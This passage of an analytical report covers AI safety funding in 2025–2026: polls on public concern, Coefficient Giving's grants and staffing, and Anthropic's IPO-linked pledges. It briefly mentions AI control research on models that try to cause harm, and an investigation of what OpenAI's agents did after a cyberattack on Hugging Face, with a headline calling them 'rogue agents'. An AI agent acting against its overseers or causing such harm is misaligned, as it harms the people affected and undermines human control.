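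Some safety research may also speed up AI progress. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it a better product, which brings in money for building the next one. Jones's model leaves out this effect, because in it more spending always lowers the risk. Suppose a project directly removes 0.02 percentage points of risk but adds 0.015 by shortening the time available for other precautions. The net reduction is 0.005 points, a quarter of the direct reduction. If the project added 0.03 points instead, it would raise the risk overall.

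This argument supports choosing projects carefully more than it supports cutting all of their budgets. Testing models for dangerous abilities probably improves products less than making models more obedient does, although companies can learn from tests too. Faster progress may also have benefits. Jones's earlier work found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI made people live longer. He also cites research by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of the FTX Future Fund, and the economist Philip Trammell, who suggest that faster growth might get humanity through a dangerous period sooner.

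### What Americans say about the risk

Polls show that most Americans are worried about AI. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys for the research website Our World in Data. He used only surveys that chose people at random, because polls that anyone can join may give badly biased results. More people were negative than positive about AI in all five, though the wording affected the size of the gap.

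*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll on the speed of AI development by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. In another national poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University asked directly about human survival. The table shows both polls beside two of the surveys in Roser's comparison.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
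|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | US adults | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 25% not so or not at all |
| Pew, 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 adults | Are you more concerned or more excited about AI? | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited |
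| Ipsos, 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults | Is AI good or bad for society? | 17% extremely bad, 2% extremely good |

The AP-NORC, Pew and Ipsos questions are paraphrased. Pew's also offered a middle answer, which 37 per cent chose. In Pew's survey, people who were more concerned than excited outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026.

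Roser reasonably takes the Quinnipiac result to mean that most Americans believe AI could threaten human survival, but Quinnipiac did not ask how likely they thought the threat was. Someone might be "somewhat concerned" whether they put the risk at one in a thousand or one in five. Many are also more concerned about a different danger from the one that much AI safety research is about. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own.

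Older polls asked whether people agreed with a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of 1,001 US voters agreed in a July 2023 YouGov poll. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a separate survey in which 59 per cent agreed and 26 per cent disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 36 per cent said that other problems mattered more, which was the most common reason.

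### Why worry is not willingness to pay

Willingness to pay is the most that a person would give up for a benefit. A person can be very worried about AI and still prefer to spend the next dollar on rent, or the next tax dollar on hospitals. Someone else may think the risk is fairly low but be willing to pay a lot to reduce it.

In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of all voters polled considered extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. Some of them may doubt that governments can do anything about the risk, which would make them unwilling to pay even if they care a great deal.

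Extinction also seems to be a poor subject for campaigns. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to make them act, and messages about existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. A politician responding to worries about AI may therefore do better by protecting workers than by funding alignment research.

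Polls often let people support every goal at once. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many said the same about protecting workers. Respondents didn't have to choose between these goals or say what either was worth.

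American poll questions that mention a drawback of AI safety rules usually describe it as slower progress. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed them. A 2025 Gallup survey found that 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules on safety and data security even if progress slowed. The results are similar when the drawback is losing the country's lead over its rivals, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a survey of 1,741 registered voters. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people in all seven countries it studied preferred rules that put safety before innovation.

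This is good evidence that people want rules. It is weaker evidence about research budgets, because most people already think AI is moving too fast and may see slowing it down as a benefit. They may also expect companies to bear the cost.

People's answers can change when a poll question includes a price. In a Politico poll on a different subject, 37 per cent of people supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23 per cent if the centre added $5 a month to their energy bills, and to 12 per cent if it added $50, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. Support for safety research might hold up better, since people see more need for it, but a poll that doesn't include a price can't show that.

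### The few surveys about money

There seems to be no published survey that asks people how much they would pay in tax, or donate, to make AI safer. The closest tax question was about AI research in general. In 2024, three in five voters opposed spending nearly $32 billion of taxpayers' money on it, according to Data for Progress' *A Strong Majority of Voters Believe Congress Shouldn’t Fund AI Innovation*. Some of these voters might still support funding safety research, but the result suggests that many voters do not want to pay for AI work merely because it is important.

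Psychologists have come closer by asking about human extinction from any cause. In one study in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, 183 Americans rated how important it was to fund work to prevent extinction, compared with areas such as education, health care and social security. The average answer was 5.43 on a scale from 1 (much less important) to 7 (much more important). However, participants did not have to take money away from schools or hospitals.

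A later set of studies did make people weigh preventing human extinction against other social problems. For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, researchers asked 1,000 Americans in January 2023 to divide limited resources between the two. Across all five studies, which covered 2,147 people in the United States and China, participants thought society should devote far more resources to preventing extinction, according to *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, another version of the paper. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, but people thought it would have to be higher before prevention became society's top priority.

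Those answers support larger budgets but don't show how much larger. Extinction prevention also includes work on nuclear war and asteroids. The 1,000 Americans came from Prolific, a website where people sign up for research studies, so they may differ from the general public.

Contingent valuation is a standard method economists use to ask people what they would pay for something. Governments have used it for environmental and cultural goods, and *Willingness to pay for basic research* (2016) applied it to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. In the referendum-style version, researchers describe a project and ask each person to accept or reject it at a single price. The price varies from person to person, so researchers can see how support falls as the price rises.

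A survey on AI safety could describe a research programme and its expected effect, then ask people whether they would vote for it if it raised their taxes by $20, $50 or $200 a year. If half accepted the $50 tax, charging it to about 260 million American adults would raise $13 billion a year, seven times what the main funders expected to give in 2026. The answers would still be hypothetical. People also find it hard to judge very small changes in risk, which researchers could check for by telling some people that the programme removes a tenth of the risk and others that it removes a hundredth. If both groups were willing to pay the same amount, their answers would mostly express general approval of the programme.

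Donations are a poor substitute for such a survey. In 2025, 2,171 people gave to Longview's public fund for work on AI and other catastrophic risks, but the millions who gave nothing may value that work too. A person might vote for a $50 tax that everyone has to pay, because it would raise billions, but see little point in giving $50 alone.

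## Coefficient Giving's growth to a billion dollars a year in 2025 and 2026

The largest part of the increase in AI safety funding after 2024 came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The grantmaker had been slow to expand its technical grants in 2023 and 2024, but in 2025 it doubled its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building. By September 2026, it expected those commitments to almost triple that year, to over $1 billion.

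### What the yearly figures count

| Millions of dollars committed | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | 46 | 157 | no figure |
| Security and field-building | 122 | 194 | no figure |
| Total for these fields | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 expected |
| Biosecurity, counted separately | 30 | 65 | over 150 by September |

The technical figures come from Coefficient Giving's annual letter of March 2026, and the second row is the total minus those figures. Technical research accounted for about 60 per cent of the growth in 2025. Berger partly credited that year's open call for research proposals. The technical team made more than 200 grants in 2025, so the average grant was below $800,000.

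A commitment may cover several years, so these totals differ from what grantees spend in a year. Suppose grantees spend half of each grant in the year of the commitment and half in the next. Spending would then have been about $260 million in 2025 and would reach about $675 million in 2026, a third less than the $1 billion committed. If commitments fell to $500 million in 2027, spending would still rise to $750 million. A drop in commitments after 2026 would therefore not necessarily mean that researchers were losing funding.

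Monthly figures are even harder to interpret, because a few large grants can produce one very high month. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. A year at that rate would come to $4.2 billion.

The total for all causes is also only approximate. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, put it at $2 billion for 2026. About half of that is a one-off $1 billion for global health charities that GiveWell recommends, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. With over $1 billion for AI and over $150 million for biosecurity, the sum exceeds $2 billion before any money for farm animals is counted. The published figures probably round the total or count some grants differently.

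### Why Coefficient Giving gave more

In March 2026, Berger still thought AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. He would accept slower growth if the slow work of creating new organisations gave the field more capacity in 2027 and 2028. By May, Luke Muehlhauser expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures for the year, as he wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

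The urgency came partly from a growing belief among staff that transformative AI might arrive within a few years. Berger had worked mainly on global health and had started each recent year half expecting AI progress to slow down. He now wrote that people who expected very capable AI soon had predicted much more accurately than he had. Coefficient Giving also pointed to AI agents that write software and to the revenue growth of AI companies. It remained uncertain about the timing, and set up a team under Claire Zabel to plan for the possibility that transformative AI would arrive soon.

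In early 2023, Open Philanthropy assumed it would spread the capital over 20 to 50 years. Shorter AI timelines weaken the case for doing so, because if AI might transform the world by 2029, a grant made in 2035 may come too late to help.

Coefficient Giving also expected new donors, many of them with shares in AI companies, and wanted the field to be ready for their money. Organisations need time to hire and plan. A group of ten people that can double its staff every year will have 40 in two years if it starts growing now, but only 20 if it waits a year. Early grants can therefore help later donors spend more money well.

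Good Ventures also wanted to give faster. Cari Tuna said that she and Dustin Moskovitz were approaching a "spend-down rate", a pace that would eventually use up their fortune (Stanford PACS, 2026). So the growth reflects the donors' plans as well as changes among the staff.

### Faster decisions

The technical team had already simplified its approval process for the 2025 call. In spring 2026, George Rosenfeld and Ryan Fugate led a wider project to speed up grants. Staff shortened their investigations and dropped steps that had delayed grants clearly above the bar. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its lead investigator, and people who know the grantee well make more of the decisions.

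Grantmakers also urged their strongest grantees to ask for more money, including for computing power and higher salaries. More than half of Coefficient Giving's grants above $20 million for AI safety and other catastrophic risks date from 2026.

Staff also spent time helping to create new organisations. Muehlhauser wrote in May that the field needed dozens of new projects, such as a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. In September, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a public call for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives. According to Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, the funder also uses talent scouts, pays a bounty for successful referrals and holds pitch days with other organisations. Employees of leading AI companies are an obvious audience, because Coefficient Giving thinks many of them could do more good by starting their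 own projects.

Berger connected this work with a change in how Coefficient Giving thinks about its grants. Many of its best grants had been far above its funding bar, but they became possible only after staff recruited a founder. Coefficient Giving would never have found them by comparing existing proposals to decide whether the next dollar would do more good in one field or another.

### The largest grants of 2026

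| Recipient | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million, partly conditional | not stated | not stated |
| Redwood Research | over $70 million | 2 years | over $35 million |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | 3 years | about $23 million |
| Kairos | $50 million | 2 years | $25 million |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | $10 million | initial grant | not stated |

These five grants come to about $358 million, more than a third of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026 and slightly more than its total for 2025.

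Resolution is a nonprofit that began in June 2026 under Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AISI. It does mathematical and experimental research on alignment, with AI systems doing part of the reasoning. Its $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving is about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it started as a nonprofit, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Of that, $108 million is certain, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmed grant.

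Coefficient Giving gave $36.6 million in November 2025 to Redwood Research, which studies AI control, meaning ways to prevent a model from causing harm even if it is trying to. After the cyberattack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI with two researchers from METR, investigating what OpenAI's agents had done.

Epoch AI, which publishes data and benchmarks that track AI progress, plans to roughly triple its capacity. Its new grant from Coefficient Giving is more than double what the funder gave it over the previous four years, and at least 2.7 times as much per year.

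Coefficient Giving gave Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, $10 million to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after first speaking with him. By comparison, it aimed to make decisions in about two months for its 2025 call for research.

### Could earlier years have been faster?

Hiring alone cannot explain growth this rapid. Coefficient Giving had nearly 150 employees at the end of 2024 and planned to hire about 70 people in 2026. Its staff would grow by less than half that year while its AI commitments were due to almost triple, so AI commitments per employee would nearly double. The AI teams may have grown faster than the rest, which would make this estimate too high. But a recruitment round for more than ten grantmakers and senior generalists closed only in May, so the people hired through it could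 have had little to do with most of August's $352 million.

This suggests that slow procedures held back some grants in 2023 and 2024, when very few people assessed technical proposals. Open Philanthropy could have let one colleague approve a grant then, since the change required no new technology.

Julian Hazell was a grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's AI policy team for two and a half years, until early 2026. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), he recalls that colleagues regularly rejected or delayed proposals because nobody had time to assess them properly, even though those proposals might well have met the bar for funding. Hazell wanted more people to become grantmakers, which could have biased his account, but he had left the organisation and was describing proposals he had seen himself.

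Still, faster procedures in 2023 would not have produced $1 billion in good grants. Kairos was founded in 2024 and Resolution in 2026, and Favaloro had found few excellent projects ready to start. The new procedures would probably have helped most with the modest grants that were waiting for attention, and some of their recipients might then have been ready for much larger grants by 2026.

### Why staff time is still short

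Coefficient Giving says that staff time remains the main obstacle to increasing its impact. Approvals are faster, but it now wants its staff to do more difficult work. Hazell spent about a third of his time on tasks other than grants, such as advising grantees and writing strategy papers. Jake Mendel, who works on technical grants, spends most of his time trying to get better proposals, for example by pitching research ideas to promising scientists.

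In March 2026, Hazell guessed that the equivalent of only 30 to 60 full-time people in the world were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He called this a low-confidence estimate that took 20 minutes. At $1 billion a year, each person would be responsible for $17 million to $33 million a year. A wider count that included programme leaders and advisers gave 70 to 90 people.

Passing money to other grantmakers may not help much. Berger compared Coefficient Giving with philanthropies of a similar size and found that it already moved more money and made more grants per employee than most. The few funders that gave much more per employee tended to do more regranting, which he thought often just shifted the work of assessing grants to another organisation's staff. FAR.AI, for example, received $12 million from Open Philanthropy to grant to other researchers, but had so little time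 for evaluation that it could consider only people whom experts had nominated, according to its *Grantmaking*.

Recruiting is difficult, and outsiders dispute why. Muehlhauser wrote that hiring rounds often ended with fewer new staff than planned, and that he had extended the May deadline because too few people applied. Scott Alexander replied that he had heard grantmakers needed about six years of experience in AI safety. He thought that if that was true, general appeals would waste the time of thousands of clever people who lacked that experience.

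Muehlhauser disagreed, naming four people he had hired at or soon after university who did well. But he could take on only so many beginners without more experienced managers to supervise them. Another reader pointed out that all four had attended Harvard or Oxford. The shortage therefore seems greatest among experienced managers, though Coefficient Giving may also overlook good candidates from less familiar backgrounds. Some of the people it finds can earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies, and Berger was considering higher pay to compete.

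### Can the field use the money?

Coefficient Giving also thinks the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. Applications to training programmes show that there are plenty of beginners. Kairos, which runs a part-time research programme called SPAR, says the programme received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500. The number of strong applicants also rose, but more slowly than the total. MATS, which trains around 100 researchers at a time, admits 4 to 7 per cent of applicants.

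Kairos thinks the biggest gap is now in generalists, the people who run programmes, manage staff and start organisations. Kairos itself grew from three people in January 2026 to 12 by the time it announced its grant, and it planned to reach 18 by the end of the year. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes FAR.AI's plan to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 over 2026. Groups this small can double quickly, but finding each new manager or research supervisor takes time.

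Some of the growth at these groups comes from people who already worked in the field. Resolution's founders came from AISI's alignment team and the research nonprofit Timaeus, and more researchers from both followed them, according to Resolution. AISI's team had run the Alignment Project, so these departures may help explain why the project's second round did not open as planned. Resolution's large budget may still let its staff do more research than they could have done before, but the field gains only that additional research.

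Higher pay also means that funding grows faster than the amount of work it supports. If a group's budget doubles while its cost per employee rises by 25 per cent, it can employ only 60 per cent more people. Kairos offers $140,000 to $195,000 for senior roles and up to $270,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area. Resolution pays well above the usual rates at nonprofits and universities, though it does not match the shares that AI companies offer. Such salaries can increase the amount of safety research by attracting people from outside the field or keeping researchers from leaving for companies, but part of the extra money will go to people who would have stayed anyway.

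Spending on computing power requires fewer new staff. The money pays for experiments on models and for AI systems that help with proofs and code. A bigger computing budget can therefore let a small team do more work, until nobody has time to choose the experiments and check the results.

People may also be producing useful work sooner after training. Kairos used to estimate that its most promising participants would take one to three years and now estimates five to nine months, partly because more people leave jobs or university to work on AI safety. It has identified about 80 past participants in full-time roles at AI safety organisations, though some would have got there without its help. If the new estimate is right, training grants made in 2026 could ease the shortage of people by 2027, but experienced managers will take longer to develop.

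### Objections to large, fast grants

A faster process leaves fewer chances to catch a mistake. Only one person besides the lead investigator has to approve a grant, so two enthusiastic people can commit millions of dollars. Quick decisions also favour people with established reputations, such as Irving and Tsimerman, because their records take less time to check. Tsimerman's Fields Medal is strong evidence of his mathematical ability but weaker evidence that he can run an institute or persuade colleagues to change subjects.

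The grants include some protection against failure. Nearly a third of Resolution's money is conditional, and Tsimerman's $10 million is only a first grant. Making grants quickly also helps, because a good founder who waits six months may take another job.

One reader of Muehlhauser's post urged caution, citing Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI, which the reader called "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight". The reader cared more about getting a public account of what had gone wrong than about a larger staff. Oliver Habryka made a similar complaint in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*. He praised GiveWell's early practice of letting donors follow its reasoning, which he thinks helped win Moskovitz's trust, but said that Coefficient Giving had largely stopped treating this as its central project.

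Publishing detailed reasons would take time from the same overworked staff, and some policy grants are sensitive. But a short explanation takes little more time to write for a large grant than for a small one, so it would be easy to justify for a grant of $70 million or $160 million. Outsiders could then check whether its predictions came true.

A funder that helps design organisations can also make them too similar. Berger warned against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors" who carry out the funder's plan. Kairos thanked its grantmakers for "substantially shaping" the strategy behind its new programmes. The grantmakers' advice may have been good, since they see much of the field, but if they misjudge the field, several organisations could repeat the same mistake.

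### Reliance on one funder

Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, but Resolution wants to raise money from others once it has shown results. FAR.AI's funding of more than $30 million in 2025 came from several sources, including Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Getting money from several donors is hard because, as Muehlhauser noted, other donors' money is scarcer than Coefficient Giving's.

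The field may be becoming slightly less dependent on Coefficient Giving. According to Manifund's figures, it supplied about 72 per cent of the main funders' AI safety giving in 2025 and would supply a little over half in 2026, despite giving far more than the year before. Much of the money expected from other funders was still only a forecast, so Coefficient Giving's actual share for 2026 could be higher.

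Relying on one fortune is risky, as Open Philanthropy found when it lost almost half its assets in 2022. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that the fortunes of Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn now depend heavily on AI. Chen, who founded Manifund, asked people in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose around 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One person quoted an AI model's estimate of 10 per cent but would have guessed higher.

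The harm from such a crash would depend on its cause. Researchers would have more time if AI stopped improving, but if one company collapsed because a rival overtook it, AI could be just as dangerous and there would be less money to study it. Some expect limited harm, because a crash would probably mean that AI was advancing more slowly and safety research was less urgent. But TNW argues that the budget for outside checks on AI companies could shrink just when those checks were most needed.

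## Anthropic's stock market listing: promised wealth and money that reaches research

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, listed its shares on the stock market on 19 November 2026. Its founders and employees had promised to give away much of their stock, and the company had set some stock aside for public purposes. At the offer price of $83 a share, the promised stock was worth about $250 billion, more than 130 times what the main AI safety funders expected to give in 2026. Little of it could become grants before spring 2027, and the founders had not decided who would receive their donations.

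The listing itself raised money for Anthropic, not for donors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the total at nearly $120 billion, including a private sale of shares to other companies. Existing shareholders who sold stock received only about $2 billion, while Anthropic kept about $117 billion after costs, mainly for computing and other business needs.

### What the founders, the company and its employees promised

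| Promise | Shares | Value at $83 a share |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent of the seven founders' equity | about 1.35 billion | $112 billion |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $70 billion |
| Employees' pledges | about 240 million | $20 billion |
| Anthropic's match for those pledges | about 560 million | $46 billion |

The founders' figure is based on their combined holding of roughly 1.69 billion shares, which Sataua (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. The value in that title is lower because it uses an earlier private share price. The employee figures are TechCrunch's estimates, adjusted to the offer price.

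The founders' pledge is the largest promise and the least certain. In its filing for the listing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to Canelakes (2026) in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The founders could give through charities, private foundations or other vehicles without giving up control of Anthropic. Together they hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote, and each founder has a say in how to use it as long as they keep at least 2 per cent of their ordinary shares.

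The Public Benefit Fund is a company owned by Anthropic, not an independent charity. It started with 5 per cent of Anthropic's shares, and the board may add another 2 per cent of the company for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value, the first of which would come at about $124.50 a share. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay money directly to particular groups of people. The announcement's main example is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic plans to keep its own AI safety research inside the company because that work has commercial value as well as public benefit. The fund's $70 billion is therefore poor evidence that outside safety research will receive money.

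Employees' gifts look more promising. About half of the staff take part in a donation-matching programme. Anthropic adds three shares for every share that longer-serving employees give, and one for every share that newer employees give. TechCrunch's figures imply an average match of about 2.3 to 1, so roughly two thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the higher rate. These donors choose their own charities, and most can give sooner than the founders.

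### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and appoints its board, has a similar fortune but is already making grants. It owns 26 per cent of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026).

The foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, about 0.8 per cent of the value of its stake. By late September it had paid out nearly $200 million. Manifund expected it to give $250 million to AI safety, which would make it the field's second-largest funder but is only about 0.2 per cent of its wealth.

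The OpenAI Foundation's giving could grow a great deal even if OpenAI's value doesn't rise. In *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 debate published in Asterisk, Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving said the foundation was technically still a public charity. He suspected that it would eventually become a private foundation, which would have to pay out about 5 per cent of its assets a year. On a $130 billion stake, that would be $6.5 billion a year.

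### When donors can give

Before pledged Anthropic shares can pay for research, the donor has to be free to sell or donate them, choose AI safety over other causes and decide how much money to release each year. Someone also has to find and assess projects to fund.

The first delay is the lock-up, a period after a listing when insiders may not sell their shares. For most Anthropic shareholders it lasts up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, but it could end sooner, after the company reports its first-quarter results. Many employees also cannot give away most of their shares before then. The founders' lock-up lasts up to 365 days, though some of their shares are due for release around day 180.

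In February 2026, Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares. But buyers were reportedly struggling to find willing sellers because many staff thought the company would become more valuable, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Employees who still think so may also keep their shares after the lock-up ends, intending to give more later.

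Many of those who do give will probably use a donor-advised fund, and Anthropic works with providers of these funds. A donor irrevocably gives money or shares to the fund, takes the tax deduction at once, and recommends grants later. Until the fund makes a grant, no working charity receives anything.

Berger and the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich disagreed about how long such money stays in the accounts. Reich called donor-advised funds "a scandal", because they don't have to pay out anything each year and their providers earn fees on money that stays invested. Berger replied that the average account pays out around 20 per cent a year. At that rate, with no investment returns, half the money would leave within about three years, compared with 13 or 14 years at the 5 per cent typical of private foundations.

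Reich accepted an average of 15 to 20 per cent but pointed out that providers don't publish figures for each account. If one $100 million account pays out $40 million and another pays nothing, the average is 20 per cent even though half the donors are inactive. Anthropic's employees are young and busy, so they might give more slowly than average, or they might give faster if they think the most important years for AI are close.

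### Which causes donors may choose

Nobody has published a survey of how Anthropic's shareholders plan to divide their gifts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, set out the founders' pledge in a January 2026 essay, where he argued that people who grow rich from AI have a responsibility to address its economic effects. He was worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Someone with this concern could as easily give to poor households or displaced workers as to research on controlling AI systems.

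Anthropic's links with effective altruism make some AI safety giving likely. Amodei and another founder, Jack Clark, have signed a public pledge to give at least 10 per cent of their income to effective charities. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence team combined. But the movement also supports global health and animal welfare. In *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*, Faisal (2026) names GiveWell and Longview Philanthropy as likely recipients, and GiveWell's top charities work on problems such as malaria.

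Nonprofits outside AI are already preparing. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, secured investment to expand its supply of the mobile phones that recipients need. The head of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds wild animal welfare research, expected "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at least one Anthropic founder would soon donate to a government savings programme for children.

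Some politically active employees may prefer campaigns to research. By March 2026, Anthropic's staff had given $401,250 to four candidates who supported AI safety rules. The company gave $40 million during the year to Public First Action, a group that advocates AI safeguards. Anthropic's larger commitments included $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places workers at nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. None of these gifts was mainly for AI safety research.

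AI safety could still receive a large share of what Anthropic's donors give, judging by comparable donors. It accounts for about half of Coefficient Giving's expected 2026 total, a quarter of the OpenAI Foundation's planned spending and most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants. Anthropic's donors may have more varied interests than these funders, so a share of 20 per cent is plausible, but it could easily be half or twice that.

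Advisers have limited influence over the choice. Berger expected new donors to defer somewhat to organisations like his, but well under 50 per cent, partly because the OpenAI Foundation held about half of the money and would make its own decisions. Effective altruism also attracts political criticism. Olson reported that the Trump White House has sharply criticised it, and that a former official attacked Amodei for a 2010 blog post comparing the badness of an adult's death with an infant's. Donors who dislike such attention could avoid unusual causes, as Good Ventures did in 2024.

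### Will donors give quickly?

Earlier waves of technology wealth produced less giving than expected, according to people who study philanthropy. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". David Callahan, who edits the news site Inside Philanthropy, said that many very rich people give little at first because they are busy and deciding takes time. But he expected Anthropic's founders to keep their promises eventually, since they would have few other uses for so much money.

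The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of effective altruism, doubted even that and warned that donors' values change as they become rich. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who also criticises the movement, had more confidence in Anthropic's staff, whom he considered "very smart and morally motivated".

Beliefs about AI could lead these donors to give sooner than earlier ones did. Soskis thought the sense that AI is both dangerous and promising should make them act more urgently. Reich agreed that people who expect AI to create material abundance within 10 or 20 years have a strong reason to give before then, because fewer problems might need charity afterwards. Employees who expect a catastrophe have an even clearer reason to give early.

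Donors who want to give quickly still need projects to fund and grantmakers to choose them. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, said that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard" and does not happen automatically. Reich said that wealthy people in Silicon Valley often want to give effectively, spend their money within their lifetimes and avoid employing a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. He said the Gates Foundation had also meant to stay small but now employs one or two thousand people.

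He proposed that donors give through organisations, such as Coefficient Giving, that pool donors' money and employ experts to choose grants. Donors would not each have to hire their own staff, but the work would move to organisations that are already short of grantmakers. It would also leave more decisions to Coefficient Giving, which already dominates AI safety funding.

### From $112 billion to $1.1 billion a year

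A simple calculation shows how much each step matters. Suppose the founders eventually give all $112 billion to foundations that pay out 5 per cent a year, and 20 per cent of each year's grants goes to AI safety:

$112 billion × 0.05 × 0.20 = $1.12 billion a year

That would add about 60 per cent to the $1.85 billion that the main funders expected to give in 2026. Because the calculation multiplies the three factors, halving any one of them halves the result:

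| Case | Value given | Paid out each year | Share for AI safety | AI safety grants a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $112 billion | 5% | 20% | $1.12 billion |
| Share price halves | $56 billion | 5% | 20% | $560 million |
| Slower giving | $112 billion | 2.5% | 20% | $560 million |
| AI safety gets half the share | $112 billion | 5% | 10% | $560 million |
| All three halve | $56 billion | 2.5% | 10% | $140 million |
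| Faster giving, larger share | $112 billion | 10% | 40% | $4.48 billion |

The highest result is 32 times the lowest, although none of the assumptions is extreme. The calculation also leaves out employees' gifts, which could arrive sooner.

A shortage of grantmakers could also limit funding. If each new grantmaker distributed $30 million a year, as Muehlhauser estimates, distributing $1.12 billion in a year would take about 37 people, which could be as many as Hazell thought were doing this work worldwide. Making a few very large grants would take fewer people but would concentrate the money in established groups.

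### The estimates of $37 billion to $40 billion

Most forecasts of the wider boom in giving rely on a May 2026 essay by Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe. As TNW summarised it, Ransohoff valued the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees at roughly $370 billion. Spending 10 per cent of that each year would provide $37 billion for all causes. Berger rounded the assets to $400 billion and got $40 billion, so his figure is not independent of Ransohoff's.

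At autumn values, the total for the same donors is somewhat lower, at $308 billion. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for $130 billion, the founders for $112 billion and the employees for $66 billion, including the match. The Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic announced after the essay appeared, would raise this to $378 billion. The estimate of assets is therefore reasonable at the offer price, but only if every pledge is kept and the new fund counts as philanthropy.

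The assumption about speed is weaker. Reich said that giving by the wealthy has stayed at about 1 to 1.5 per cent a year through earlier waves of wealth. The comparison with Ransohoff's 10 per cent isn't exact, because that figure applies to money already meant for charity. But the founders can change their minds until they transfer their shares, so the record of rich people in general is still a useful guide.

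| Charitable assets | Paid out each year | New giving a year |
|---|---|---|
| $370 billion | 1.5% | $5.6 billion |
| $370 billion | 5% | $18.5 billion |
| $370 billion | 10% | $37 billion |
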